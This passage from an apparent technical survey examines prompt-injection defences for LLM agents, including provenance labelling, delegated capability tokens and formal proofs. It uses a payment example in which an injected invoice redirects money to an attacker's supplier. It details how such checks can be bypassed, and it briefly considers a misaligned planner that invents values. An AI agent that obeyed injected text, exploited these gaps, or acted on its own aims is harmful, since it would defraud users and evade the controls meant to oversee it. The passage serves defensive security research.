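CaMeL, FIDES and PACT check the values in tool calls. Any of them could also check the values in a grant if the system treated "issue a token" as a tool, with the supplier, amount and expiry time as its arguments. The interpreter or monitor would have to keep the signing key where the delegator couldn't access it. No published system appears to work this way, though several store related information in the token.

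AgentCap checks the source of a protected value when it issues the original token. For delegated tokens, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe checks of the signature, narrowing and revocation at every step of the chain, but none of these checks covers where a value came from. *AIP* (2026) describes a token that records "provenance", but uses the word to mean which agents passed the authority on. Each delegation must also state its purpose, but the delegator writes that statement, so a manipulated delegator could write that supplier 31 had taken over supplier 17's billing.

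*CAPMAS* (2026) comes closest. It stores the user's original request in a macaroon as a caveat. In its example, a personnel system has no function for the exact calculation the user wants, so the agent has to get broad permission to read employee records, but the token still contains the request. In the payment example, an enforcement point could compare a token for supplier 31 with the request to pay supplier 17. Comparing a token with a sentence takes judgement, though, and probably another language model, which would have the same problem as Claude Code's classifier when the request names no supplier.

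A strict check on the source of each caveat would still leave a manipulated delegator an easy way out. Suppose the user asked for 480 euros to go to supplier 17:

| Token the delegator proposes | Source of the supplier value | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 17, exactly 480 | The user's request | Accepted |
| exactly 31, 0 to 5,000 | The invoice | Refused |
| any of the 40, 0 to 5,000 | The developer's root token | Accepted |

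The last token copies the root token, so all its values have a trusted source. But a subagent that reads the invoice can still use the token to pay supplier 31. To prevent this, the system also has to check the source of the supplier value when the subagent makes the payment.

If the system checks every payment this way, it will refuse to pay supplier 31 whatever the token allows, so checking the grant adds little. Checking the grant matters more when the subagent runs somewhere that doesn't track sources, such as another company's servers. The payment tool then receives the number 31 and a valid signature, but no reliable record of where the number came from. Delegation is therefore the last chance to check the number, and the grant has to be narrow by then.

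### When the label gets lost

A delegator might read "please remit to our partner, no. 31" and later write "supplier 31". CaMeL and FIDES can handle this paraphrase because they label everything a model writes according to everything it has read, regardless of wording. This is cautious, since most of what a model reads may have no bearing on a particular value. But Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, point out that every input can influence a model's output to some extent. Measuring how much usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

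PACT can work out a value's source afterwards by looking for exact matches, applying some rules, and using a language model to classify the rest. On 20 real tools, it identified the source correctly 77.4 percent of the time and the argument's role 87.1 percent of the time. When the source is unclear, PACT defaults to the less trusted one, so some of its errors block legitimate calls instead of allowing attacks.

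Matching text can also make a program trust a value it shouldn't. If the user writes "Pay supplier 17's invoice by the 31st", a program that only searched for the number would find 31 in the request and could wrongly trust it as a supplier number. PACT's rules depend on an argument's role, which might prevent that error.

Delegation adds another place to lose the label. A subagent may read the invoice and report that supplier 31 now handles the billing. If the delegator's system labels the report as trusted, the attacker's supplier number gets that label too, even though it came from the invoice. In a controlled test without delegation, the share of attacks PACT stopped fell from 100 to 80 percent when Fan and colleagues switched off the part that tracks sources from one step to the next.

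### Values that only untrusted text contains

A new supplier's bank details usually arrive in an e-mail or on an invoice, and the company has no record to compare them with. A strict provenance check therefore blocks genuine suppliers as well as fraudulent ones. The problem is worse in a request Kim and colleagues describe, where a user asks an agent to find a program's installation instructions online and follow them. Here the user wants an unknown web page to determine what the agent runs.

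Dongol (2026) proves a related result in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. The paper compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if an injection can't make it reveal anything about the user's data that the reference agent couldn't also reveal. Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked the results.

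In one of Dongol's cases, a quarantined model drafts a reply to an attacker's e-mail using the user's private notes. If the system doesn't label values, the model can copy the notes into the reply, so separating the two models isn't enough. With labels like CaMeL's, the agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but only because the check refuses every reply based on the notes, including legitimate ones. These labels protect secrets, whereas the payment example needs labels that protect the choice of supplier. A check that refuses every supplier number taken from an invoice is also safe, but it refuses correct numbers too.

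A trusted person or program has to confirm a genuine new supplier's account before the payment can go through. PACT allows a trusted procedure to issue a certificate for a value that would otherwise fail the check. The certificate covers only the failed condition and particular roles, and PACT keeps the value's original source on record. A company could use a program that looks up the account in a bank's register, or have an employee phone the supplier on a number obtained independently of the invoice.

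Like the finance officer in the macaroon example, the employee should approve an exact payment. One of Dongol's cases gives another reason for this. In it, a user approves sending a reply. If the approval covers any message, an injected message containing private data can use it up, and the real reply then fails. If the approval covers only the exact text, no other message can be sent. The proof assumes the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

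### Untrusted text that chooses between trusted values

Suppose the user writes, "Pay supplier 17 or supplier 31, whichever sent the invoice." A planner could turn this into a program that pays 17 if the quarantined model reads "17" on the invoice and pays 31 otherwise. Both numbers come from the user, so a check on where the payment's arguments came from accepts either one, even though the invoice's text determines which supplier gets paid.

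Dongol proves that a similar gap can leak secrets. The plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so both pass the check, but a manipulated answer can make the choice between them depend on the user's private notes. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values according to the conditions that led to them, which should close this gap, though Dongol doesn't model it. The paper excludes attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, so its proof doesn't directly cover redirected payments.

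Plans with many branches give an attacker more of these choices. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program with loops and branches before it sees the screen, and reports from a quarantined model then determine which branch runs. The system stops if a separate check detects an attack, but the planner still has to make every branch safe.

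Costa and colleagues propose limiting how much information an untrusted answer can contain. A yes-or-no answer is too small to hold an injected instruction, so a policy might let it influence an important action. The policy could treat a choice from a fixed list the same way. A choice from 40 suppliers contains only about 5.3 bits of information, but that is enough to pick supplier 31. Limiting the size of an answer therefore keeps new instructions from reaching the planner, but the payment can still go to the wrong supplier.

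### A planner with its own aims

Like SEAgent's rules, these checks offer little protection against a misaligned planner. If a planner in FIDES has read only the user's request, everything it writes gets the label T, including an invented supplier 31. A number that an aligned planner made up by mistake would also get the label T. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models can misread a request even when all the data is trusted, and Dongol assumes that the planner is correct.

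A stricter check could require the supplier's number to appear in the user's request or the purchase order, regardless of who wrote it into the plan. This would catch the invented 31 if those sources mentioned only supplier 17. It would not stop a payment to supplier 31 if the user had written, "Pay supplier 17. Supplier 31's invoice is a duplicate, so ignore it." Both numbers would then come from a trusted source, and the check would not record which supplier the user wanted to pay.
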